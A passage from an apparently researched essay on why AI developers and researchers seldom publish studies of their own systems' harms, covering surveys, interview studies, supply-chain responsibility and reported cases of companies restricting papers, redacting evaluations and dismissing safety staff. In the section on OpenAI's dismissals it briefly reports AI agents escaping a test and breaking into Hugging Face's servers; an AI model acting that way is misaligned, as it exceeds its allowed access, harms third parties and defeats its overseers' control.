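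Some respondents may have given the answer that sounded most responsible. It is easy to agree that creators should be accountable, and people tend to agree with statements that a survey puts in front of them. The open-ended question is less prone to this problem because it suggests no answer, and only 3% of the replies concerned irresponsibility by developers or users. The question asked for a single worry, so the 3% isn't a fair measure of how many people care about irresponsibility. But it does suggest that researchers endorse responsibility when asked more often than they bring it up themselves.

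However, respondents also gave unflattering answers, such as that they pay no attention to social science. If the wish to look good had shaped every answer, there should have been fewer such answers. Loakman and Lin tried to encourage honesty by collecting only broad personal details, since some respondents might disagree with their organisations' public positions.

The survey also included few company staff. Only 23% of the UCL respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and some of those worked for governments. O'Donovan and colleagues do not break down the answers about creators' responsibility by sector. Two-thirds of the whole sample could have agreed even if nobody in industry or government did, as long as 87% of university researchers agreed. This is unlikely, because the two groups gave closely matching answers to other questions, but the survey can't establish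 what staff at a few frontier labs believe.

However, the lack of company staff in the UCL survey hardly matters for understanding university builders. Most respondents worked at universities, where researchers also publish little on systems in use. Confidentiality can't explain much of that gap, but norms, lack of credit and the belief that the work is someone else's job might.

Opinions may also have changed since these surveys. The UCL team finished theirs before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. About 40% of its respondents disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions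 differ, so the two surveys don't measure a trend.

A better test of the gap would compare each researcher's survey answers with their own papers. Much of the necessary information exists, because the UCL team and Grace and colleagues both found their respondents through published work, but respondents would have to agree to the comparison. If the people who felt most responsible published no more than others on the failures of their own systems, raising concern among researchers would probably do little to increase such work.

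## Interviews and fieldwork in laboratories and companies

Surveys show that many researchers feel responsible for what they build, but don't explain why so few study it once people use it. Interviewers can ask builders about particular projects, and fieldworkers can watch them at work. Most have asked how people build AI responsibly rather than what they publish. Their findings bear on publication only indirectly, because a team must look for harm before it can report any, and may look hard without publishing anything.

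### What builders count as work

In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs meant to copy the judgement of a specialist such as a doctor. The builders questioned specialists and turned their answers into rules. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, did extended fieldwork among the builders. She reported in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" selectively and systematically left things out when they described their own jobs. Forsythe connected this to the selective way they questioned the specialists.

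The finished programs had gaps too. In real situations they tended to fail, or "fall off the knowledge cliff", as the builders put it, because their rules covered only part of what the expert knew. The builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe argued that their own unspoken assumptions had helped cause it. For instance, a builder who thinks a doctor's work consists of diagnosis may never ask how the doctor gets a frightened patient to describe the symptoms.

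Builders who see a failure as purely technical naturally respond with a technical paper about a better way to store rules. To study how they had questioned the doctors, they would have to see the questioning as part of their work, and as something they could have done badly. Forsythe's fieldwork is fairly direct evidence for disciplinary identity as an explanation, since she watched what people did as well as listening to them. But it comes from one community more than thirty years ago, and it concerns programs that didn't work rather than programs that hurt people.

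Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, then became a social scientist, a change he described in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. According to Agre (1997), the result of an AI project was a working program whose method seemed original and widely useful, and people told the history of the field mainly as a series of programs. Anyone who disliked a colleague's account of reasoning could build a program based on a better one, but nobody felt obliged to listen until the program ran.

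Agre often heard researchers say outright that they should not criticise one another's work. The only argument they accepted was that one system did better than another on the same problem. He warned that if every paper has to end with a new working system, many valuable criticisms will never be published. A builder's study of a failed product faces the same obstacle, because it too may end without a new system. Publication norms are hard to separate from disciplinary identity here, because the reviewers who reject such a paper belong to the field and share its view of what counts as a result.

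Agre thought part of the trouble was that AI was both a science and a branch of engineering. A scientist has to answer evidence against a claim about the mind, while an engineer only has to show that a device is useful. AI researchers made claims about knowledge and learning, then rejected objections to those claims as irrelevant to whether the program worked. Hoffman (2015) later studied two academic AI laboratories whose members were still balancing scientific understanding against usable technology.

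But engineers accept criticism of a program's usefulness, such as a hospital's report that it fails to identify sick patients, as legitimate. Agre's account therefore explains why they reject philosophical objections better than it explains why reports of practical failure are scarce.

Agre also found it hard to state his objections in the field's own language. AI researchers used the word "planning" both for a particular kind of program and for any orderly behaviour. When he argued that people get through much of daily life without plans, colleagues thought he was denying that daily life had any order. If he wrote a program on a different principle, they could describe that as planning too. For years he could also read philosophy and social science only as if they were specifications for a machine, though he badly wanted to learn from them. Bao's survey linked scientists' plans to use social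 science to their opinion of it, but Agre's experience suggests that scientists can think well of social science and still struggle to use it.

Agre eventually published an account of the limits of his own systems. He had written RA, a program that moved simulated blocks, and helped David Chapman with Pengi, which played a video game. Both were meant to show that a program could respond to its situation from moment to moment without a plan. A few years later he concluded that both had kept an assumption they were supposed to replace, because each viewed its world from above. RA's blocks were labeled with their names, so the program never had to work out which was which. Pengi had no body and so no particular place in the game. Anything on the screen might therefore matter, and the program constantly had trouble selecting what to watch.

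He did not consider either program a failure. He thought such difficulties were worth studying because some of them reveal confusions in the field as a whole. He had left AI by the time his account appeared in 1997, in a book that brought social science together with technical work.

Agre's funders do not seem to have kept him from criticizing AI. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years of graduate school, and ARPA, the US military's research agency, paid him later. Some of that money supported him while he read literary theory. MIT gave students wide freedom to follow odd interests if it considered them clever. So AI could have little self-criticism even if no employer or sponsor forbade it. Funders may still have affected which ideas spread, since Agre thought the Pengi paper became popular partly because the military had become interested in battlefield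 robots that could cope with changing conditions.

Agre's memoir of leaving the field is one person's account and limited evidence about the people who stayed. He also acknowledged that he understood much of this only afterwards. Scholars are still drawn to his proposal for a "critical technical practice", in which builders examine the assumptions behind their methods. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masis (2025) reconstructs it as a view of AI as "mathematized philosophy". The field has changed since Agre's day, though, and many papers now report tests of existing models instead of a new system.

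### Why university researchers rarely look for harm

University computer scientists now talk readily about the harm their work could do, but they seldom look for it until something forces them to. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 of them at ten research-intensive North American universities for *That's important, but* (2023). They chose people whose applied research had led, or could lead, to systems that the public uses. Nine worked mainly in AI or closely related areas. Half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, half were professors, and all had some industry experience.

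All 20 researchers interviewed said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so until something prompted them. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 had already seen their own research have unintended consequences. These could be good or bad, although the study focused on harmful ones.

People usually thought about the consequences of their work when they applied for a grant, sought approval from an ethics board or wrote a conference's ethics statement, or when an unexpected event forced them to. In one case, a student's team released a prototype, and the public tried more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave. The student spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter, and the team eventually issued a public disclaimer.

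Several participants relied on an institutional review board, the committee that protects human subjects in American research. One believed it "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects" of a project. But federal rules bar these boards from considering consequences for society, and many AI projects never reach them because they involve no human subjects.

Others relied on their good intentions. One participant whose research aimed to reduce an existing problem saw little sense in worrying about negative consequences. Another, who worked on language technology, thought anyone wanting to mass-produce fake news would probably use a different model. Many participants thought their work was too early or too obscure to do harm, but none could say at what stage someone should start checking. This surprised Do and colleagues because they had picked people with applied projects and industry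 experience.

The interviews give mixed evidence for disciplinary identity as an explanation. Two participants described colleagues, rather than themselves, as studying algorithms and leaving social questions to policymakers or somebody else. Some said they were not responsible for what others do with their research. One described a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and had accepted this because it was part of the reason the project was funded. More often, participants accepted the responsibility and explained why they did not act on it.

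One of the main reasons was lack of time, which participants blamed on the pressure to publish. One said that researchers want to keep going and get results rather than stop to think about consequences. A professor of human-computer interaction said that machine learning researchers can have a paper three months after starting a project. Another participant said that most reviewers do not seriously consider broader impacts when deciding whether to accept a paper. The authors whom Smith and colleagues interviewed did not expect reviewers to do so either.

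Participants also did not know how to look for harm. None had used aids such as sets of cards that prompt designers to imagine how a product could go wrong. Students assumed that their advisers would spot problems, while several faculty members thought that students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton listed ignorance and a preoccupation with immediate results among the causes of unanticipated consequences, and Do and colleagues recognise both in their interviews. If ignorance is a large part of the problem, a conference that offered more credit for studies of harm would at first get many poor ones.

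### Harm that researchers find but do not publish

Two interview participants discovered harmful consequences of their work after they had published and deployed it. They wanted to tell other researchers, even though they thought it would be a burden and might damage their careers. But they could not revise the published paper without retracting it or adding enough new research to make a further contribution. Neither managed to share what they had learned.

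These researchers had no convenient place in academic publishing to report a later discovery about an old system. No employer had silenced them, and Do and colleagues do not mention any trade secret. The researchers could probably have worked around the obstacle, since it is often possible to post a revised preprint or write about the problem on a personal website. But that would leave the version in the conference proceedings unchanged and bring them less credit than a new paper.

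Other discoveries may be lost when a project ends. Three participants described abandoning a project or an idea because of its consequences. This may have been responsible, but an abandoned project seldom becomes a paper, so another team may try the same thing. One participant searched papers on similar work for earlier problems and often found none recorded. Do and colleagues suggest that conferences accept "experience reports" on projects that researchers changed or cancelled after discovering a social effect. They also suggest that digital libraries let authors add lessons to published papers.

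Do and colleagues also suggest that academics may have less reason than companies to investigate consequences, because they don't expect to affect many people and are less likely to face a public backlash. Besiroglu and colleagues, by contrast, expect academics to be the more candid group. Both could be right if companies investigate more and academics disclose more of what they find, but then neither group would produce many studies of its own systems.

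### How responsibility moves along a supply chain

Software developers usually assemble products from components that other people have made, and many people contribute to a modern AI system in this way. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers about how this affects their sense of responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

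Suppose the laboratory made the X-ray program from earlier by adapting a general image-recognition model that another team had released, and a software company then built the program into the screens hospitals use. The table lists what each could reasonably say if the program missed cases of pneumonia.

| Who | What they control | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the general model | How the model learns to recognise images | They never offered it for medical use |
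| University laboratory | The X-rays used for training and the accuracy tests | The paper stated that all the X-rays came from one city |
| Software company | How results appear on the screen | It displayed the program's answers correctly |
| Hospital | Staff training and patient records | It relied on the suppliers' tests |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about a risk its suppliers created. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only once people use the system.

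In the X-ray case, the laboratory's program might mark its results for unfamiliar images as uncertain, and the software company might reduce those results to "pneumonia" or "clear". Doctors would then see "clear" where the program had marked a result as uncertain. Each team could publish an honest study of its own component, and none of those studies would mention the missed patients. Finding them would require the laboratory's test results, the company's display settings and the hospital's records, which belong to three organisations. Builders still know more about their own component than outsiders do, but in a long supply chain perhaps no builder knows how the whole system fails.

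Developers can also pass responsibility to their users. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that industry developers did so even when they were committed to preventing harm. They mostly thought of harm as physical, and usually treated responsibility as a matter of money, customer relations or law rather than ethics. One developer who worked on AI for healthcare, however, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Developers who are closer to their users may therefore find it harder to pass on responsibility for harm, though one respondent is not enough to establish this.

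Developers of open-source software, which anyone may take and change, have even less influence over how it is used. Do and colleagues cite an interview study of contributors to open-source software for deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings. The contributors felt unable to control how others used the software because free use is a core principle of open source.

A dispute over harm can end with a penalty for just one of the parties involved. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of automated calls in which AI imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting them. Such a fine gives telephone companies a reason to check the calls they carry, but does little to make the developer of a voice generator study how people misuse it. The paper describes the general result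 of dispersed control and poor record-keeping as a "nobody's fault" environment.

Modular building can strengthen disciplinary identity, because an engineer's job may really end at the edge of a component. Confidentiality can also interfere at more points, since each contract between suppliers can restrict what they share. But the division of labour is partly legitimate, and no team can foresee everything other people will do with a general tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. On that basis, the laboratory would owe the hospital a clear account of its tests.

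### What staff inside companies can do

Many company employees try to reduce harm, and several interview studies examine what gets in their way. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) conducted 35 interviews and an anonymous survey of 267 machine learning practitioners to learn what commercial product teams needed to build fairer systems. The solutions in the research literature matched the teams' problems in some areas but not in others.

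This mismatch is partly a result of builders' silence. When product teams rarely publish the problems they run into, academic researchers have to guess which problems matter, and may design tools that the teams cannot use. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft Research, so at least one large company let its researchers publish on the difficulties product teams face. But a study that combines answers from hundreds of practitioners need not expose any particular product. Holstein and colleagues could therefore describe an industry's problems with much less legal and commercial risk than a company takes when it describes its own system's failures.

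In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked which features of an organisation help or hinder responsible AI work. They interviewed practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI. The researchers came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. None listed a university affiliation, which is unusual because most studies of industry practice include university researchers.

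Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners about how companies worked at the time and what processes they hoped to have in future, then mapped what it would take to get from one to the other. Their approach assumes that good intentions are not enough and that an employee's success depends on the organisation's culture and structure. This assumption fits the survey evidence.

Employees whose job is to promote AI ethics inside technology companies can put their careers at risk. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) studied people in these jobs and found that policies, practices and outcomes had become "decoupled". For example, a company might announce a fairness policy without changing how its teams work or what its products do.

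The ethics workers had little formal authority or support from above, and their companies put products and performance figures first. To change anything, they had to persuade colleagues through personal influence. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to promote a cause throughout the company much as a founder promotes a business. This often put them at high personal risk, which could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues consider this ironic in a field that is supposed to protect such people.

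Other research also attributes the problem more to power than to a lack of awareness. Do and colleagues cite Rob Kling's book *Computerization and Controversy*, which describes how the balance of power between programmers and employers can prevent discussion of ethical problems in a product. *Power and Play* (2024) is about how free team members feel to criticise when they discuss AI ethics. It cites a study by Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), whose title begins *It's about power*, on software engineers' ethical concerns and what the engineers feel they can do about them.

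If power is the main obstacle, training engineers to recognise harm will achieve little unless they can also delay a product or protect themselves when they object. Mousicos's more recent report of AI workers who keep quiet in meetings also suggests that power is the obstacle. Publicly reported dismissals and resignations may add to workers' fear of objecting, although they involve a few people whose disputes with their employers had particular causes.

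### From responsible building to publishing

An employee who cannot delay a product launch probably also lacks the authority to publish a damaging study of that product. This is an inference, because none of the company studies was designed to examine how firms decide which papers employees may publish. A company could give its ethics staff real power over products and still keep all their findings private. Conversely, employees who fail to change a product might publish in the hope that outsiders will put pressure on the company.

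Before a study of a harm can be published, somebody has to look for the harm, treat it as part of the job, raise it with colleagues and get permission to write about it. A conference or journal then has to accept the paper, unless the company publishes it directly. The university interviews cover the beginning and end of this process. They show that researchers seldom look for harms and that two who found something had nowhere convenient to report it. Ali and colleagues' study covers the stage at which employees raise a problem. The interviews provide the least evidence about permission, the stage at which trade secrets and fear of lawsuits should matter most.

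The lack of complaints about lawyers in these studies does not count against the confidentiality explanation. Most of Do and colleagues' participants had no commercial product to protect, and ethics workers who struggle to get a problem fixed may never ask to publish it. A better study would examine cases in which company researchers had written up a failure and identify who approved, changed or stopped the paper.

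### Who talks and what they know about themselves

Do and colleagues stopped recruiting after 20 interviews, when they had a varied group and new interviews were adding little. This is a sensible way to find the range of explanations for a problem, but it cannot show how common the problem is. None of the 20 looked for harm in advance, but this does not show that the practice is rare among computer scientists. Do and colleagues expect that researchers who work on ethics, belong to minority groups or do more theoretical work might answer differently.

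As in the surveys, the people who agreed to take part probably cared more about the subject than those who declined. Do and colleagues also warn that their participants may have exaggerated their concern and played down harm they had caused. Exaggerated concern would make the gap between beliefs and behaviour look wider than it is, and playing down harm would hide some of the behaviour.

In companies, the employer can affect who takes part. Staff may need permission to speak to a researcher, or may have signed agreements that prevent them from describing a product. Former staff may be able to speak most freely but may be unusually critical, while those who speak with the company's approval may be unusually loyal. An anonymous survey like Holstein and colleagues' reduces the danger to individuals, but nobody can check the answers against what happened to the product.

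The interviews with company staff are also getting old. The studies led by Holstein, Rakova and Ali appeared between 2018 and 2023, and none is specifically about the frontier labs. A lab that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people has a much bigger safety staff than most companies had in those years, and much more to lose from an embarrassing paper. Its employees could be better protected than the ethics entrepreneurs were, or under more pressure.

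Even a candid participant may not know the real reason for a decision. The builders Forsythe studied left out parts of their work when they described it, and Agre needed years to notice assumptions he had absorbed as a student. Do and colleagues describe their participants' ways of avoiding responsibility as unintentional. A researcher who blames lack of time may be right, but might still spend a free month on another experiment. Interviews are therefore better at finding reasons that people recognise, such as deadlines and reviewers, than habits they share with everyone around them. Disciplinary identity consists largely of such habits, so interviews alone may understate it.

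Forsythe watched people while they worked, so she could compare what they did with what they said. A fieldworker in an AI company today could follow one product failure from the first complaint to the last meeting about it, and record whether and when anyone suggested publishing it. The company would have to let the fieldworker in and allow the results to be published, and it has much the same reasons to refuse as it has for not publishing the failure itself.

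## Reported cases of companies holding back research

Researchers at AI companies usually need permission to submit a paper, but the interview studies contain little about how companies decide. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked messages, anonymous staff and public disputes. These sources describe several ways companies stop or change papers, some of which still work after the author has left.

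### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google has long checked its scientists' papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 it added another check, telling researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued certain subjects. These included face analysis, race, gender, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes the change, drawing on internal messages and interviews with researchers.

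The extra review therefore explicitly covered research on the risks of Google's own systems. Its main purpose can't have been to protect trade secrets, because the ordinary review already did that. Google also warned staff that projects that looked harmless could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", which fits the incentive explanation better than the confidentiality one.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems like the one that chooses videos on YouTube. A senior manager told the paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the final version, the authors wrote instead that such systems could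 promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

Another team found that a language model could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. According to a person familiar with the draft, the team wrote that this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. They removed the legal points after Google's review, and Google published the rest. The model was OpenAI's GPT-2, but Google also trained its own models on text from the internet, so the same legal questions could apply to Google.

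This is the clearest reported example of a company removing remarks about its legal risk from a paper. Google let the paper include the technical result, which was more useful to competitors and attackers than the remarks about law. Its lawyers may have thought the engineers were giving bad legal advice, but the removal still kept readers from seeing the builders' own view of the legal risk.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had said that month that the company published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

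### The departure of Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. According to Karen Hao's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), the draft covered the energy such models use, the prejudice in their training text and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was using a language model in its search engine at the time.

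Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had objected and why. Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the draft for internal review only a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. He also said they had ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. Even if both complaints were true, they would not necessarily explain Google's decision, because authors can add missing citations and the conference had its own reviewers to judge the paper's quality.

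"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Google could keep its employees' names off the paper, but it had no authority over Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington. Outside co-authors make a paper harder to stop. Companies may therefore find it easiest to hold back studies that depend entirely on internal data and staff, which outsiders are also least able to repeat.

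### Delays and unwelcome findings

Seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers told Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish research. Heikkilä and Morris reported in April 2025 that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months.

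This kind of embargo protects a new method while Google puts it into a product, but it can also delay a study of a product's failures until the study is out of date.

Keeping valuable research from competitors does not explain every case the researchers described. One said Google had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper would have embarrassed Google but given away little of value, since anyone with access to both products could run such a comparison. However, this account comes from one unnamed person, and the researchers may have overrated their paper.

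The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave other companies a chance to fix the flaws before publication. DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

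Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025) cites four people who said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings on AI's possible harm to the economy. This reluctance reportedly contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate.

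Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, he wrote, it should build solutions as well as describe problems. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the team's scope.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a fault that OpenAI can fix, but it is much harder to follow for a finding about unemployment, which no AI company can solve.

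Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, helped write several versions of its publication policy. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he said that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry but that OpenAI's had become too much for him.

### Agreements with departing staff

Former employees could publish what their companies would not, unless they have agreed not to. A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential.

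In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose confidential information or criticize the company. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

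Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the threat to do so and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released former employees from the ban on criticising the company, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

A few weeks later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks. According to VentureBeat, they also asked companies to let employees raise these concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

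With that exception, a company worried only about secrets could accept the signatories' proposal. OpenAI's ban on criticism was not limited to secrets, so it must have been meant at least partly to protect the company's image.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the letter's signatories gave few details of the risks they had seen. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving more. People with serious evidence would have had to write much the same letter as people with only a general worry, so we can learn something about the agreements from it, but very little about what they concealed.

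### Redactions in outside assessments

A company can also invite outsiders to study it but keep control of what they publish. In 2026 Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. METR saw training data, forecasts and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

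METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check most of the assessment's reasoning.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked to see the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, calling the missing material "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the need to keep material from competitors was no reason to refuse Parliament a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He said the refusal added to concern that companies were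 putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. Rivals that learn its methods could take its customers, but Anthropic also says that AI is advancing dangerously fast, and faster rivals would add to the danger. Byrne's request will help test how far Anthropic's concern is about rivals, because a few MPs reading a confidential copy would not speed up another developer unless somebody leaked it.

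These redactions do not seem to have been meant mainly to hide bad news, because METR still published an alarming conclusion. METR also published criticism in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). For instance, it objected that a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

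METR has also objected less to earlier redactions. METR (2025) judged those in an Anthropic report on sabotage to be justified on balance. METR also said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The heavy redactions in November may therefore reflect the subject, because a report on how a company speeds up its research contains more that a rival could copy than a report on whether its AI agents misbehave.

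Some evaluators and commentators accept redactions in exchange for access. If companies had to publish everything an evaluator saw, they might show evaluators much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thought the redacted report was still worth having. He suggested that the US Congress demand the complete version.

A company can redact passages from a report or leave evidence out from the start. Redactions are visible when the evaluator has the right to mention them, as METR did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its February report, as well as a separate private document with some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Readers of the public report could see that passages were missing, but they would not have known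 about the private document without METR's review.

Companies can also withhold information through careful wording. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement matched the best estimate but left out this uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

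Admitting that doubt in August probably would not have helped a competitor, since Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two in November. The company may have wanted to avoid alarm, or just to keep the sentence simple.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In July the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the competing accounts of the firings.

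Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press.

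OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The company adds that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face.

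Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence is not evidence that it lacked grounds. Google gave a similar reason when it fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been looking through her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Researchers who gather proof of a problem will often handle confidential material, so a company that enforces its confidentiality rules can end up punishing critics, whether or not it intends to.

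None of the three OpenAI researchers has described a paper that the company blocked. METR had already published its detailed report on Hugging Face in late August, so the firings could not have suppressed it, but they could affect what comes later. The three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. A month earlier, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to Altman about reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of the incident.

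The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on OpenAI's real reasons. Employees who don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't know how much they can safely tell an evaluator, so their safest choice is to say less.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Fear of liability probably grew in late 2026, when critics and regulators began to use AI companies' own words and records against them. In San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

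A company lawyer could easily conclude that warnings are legally risky for the company. If a speech about the risks of AI in general is useful to a plaintiff, a paper in which the company's own scientists measure a fault in its product should be even more useful. Even if the plaintiff lost, the case would be expensive to defend.

But the lawsuit has not stopped all company leaders from giving warnings. According to White's letter to Byrne, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay in the week of 4 December, about three weeks after the suit, calling for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such warnings are safer than an admission about one product because they concern the whole industry and may help Anthropic influence new laws.

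The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain records that companies never published. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

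Keeping a paper private gives a company little protection from investigators, because the FTC can subpoena the draft and the test results behind it. A company that fears an investigation therefore has more reason to avoid doing the study than to avoid publishing it. Mark Zuckerberg considered avoiding such studies at Meta.

Investigations can also encourage disclosure. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive practices, and a company that advertises a product as safe while hiding a known fault is easier to pursue than one that told its customers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company has repaired the fault. If it has, publishing makes sense because it can show that it acted responsibly. Publishing is riskier when the problem remains and people are still getting hurt.

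There is little direct evidence that liability keeps AI research unpublished. The best example is the edit to Google's paper on copied training text, and that edit removed a discussion of law rather than a finding. Nobody has reported that a company withdrew a paper because of the Public Citizen suit or the FTC's demands, but both are only weeks old.

### Withholding research to prevent misuse

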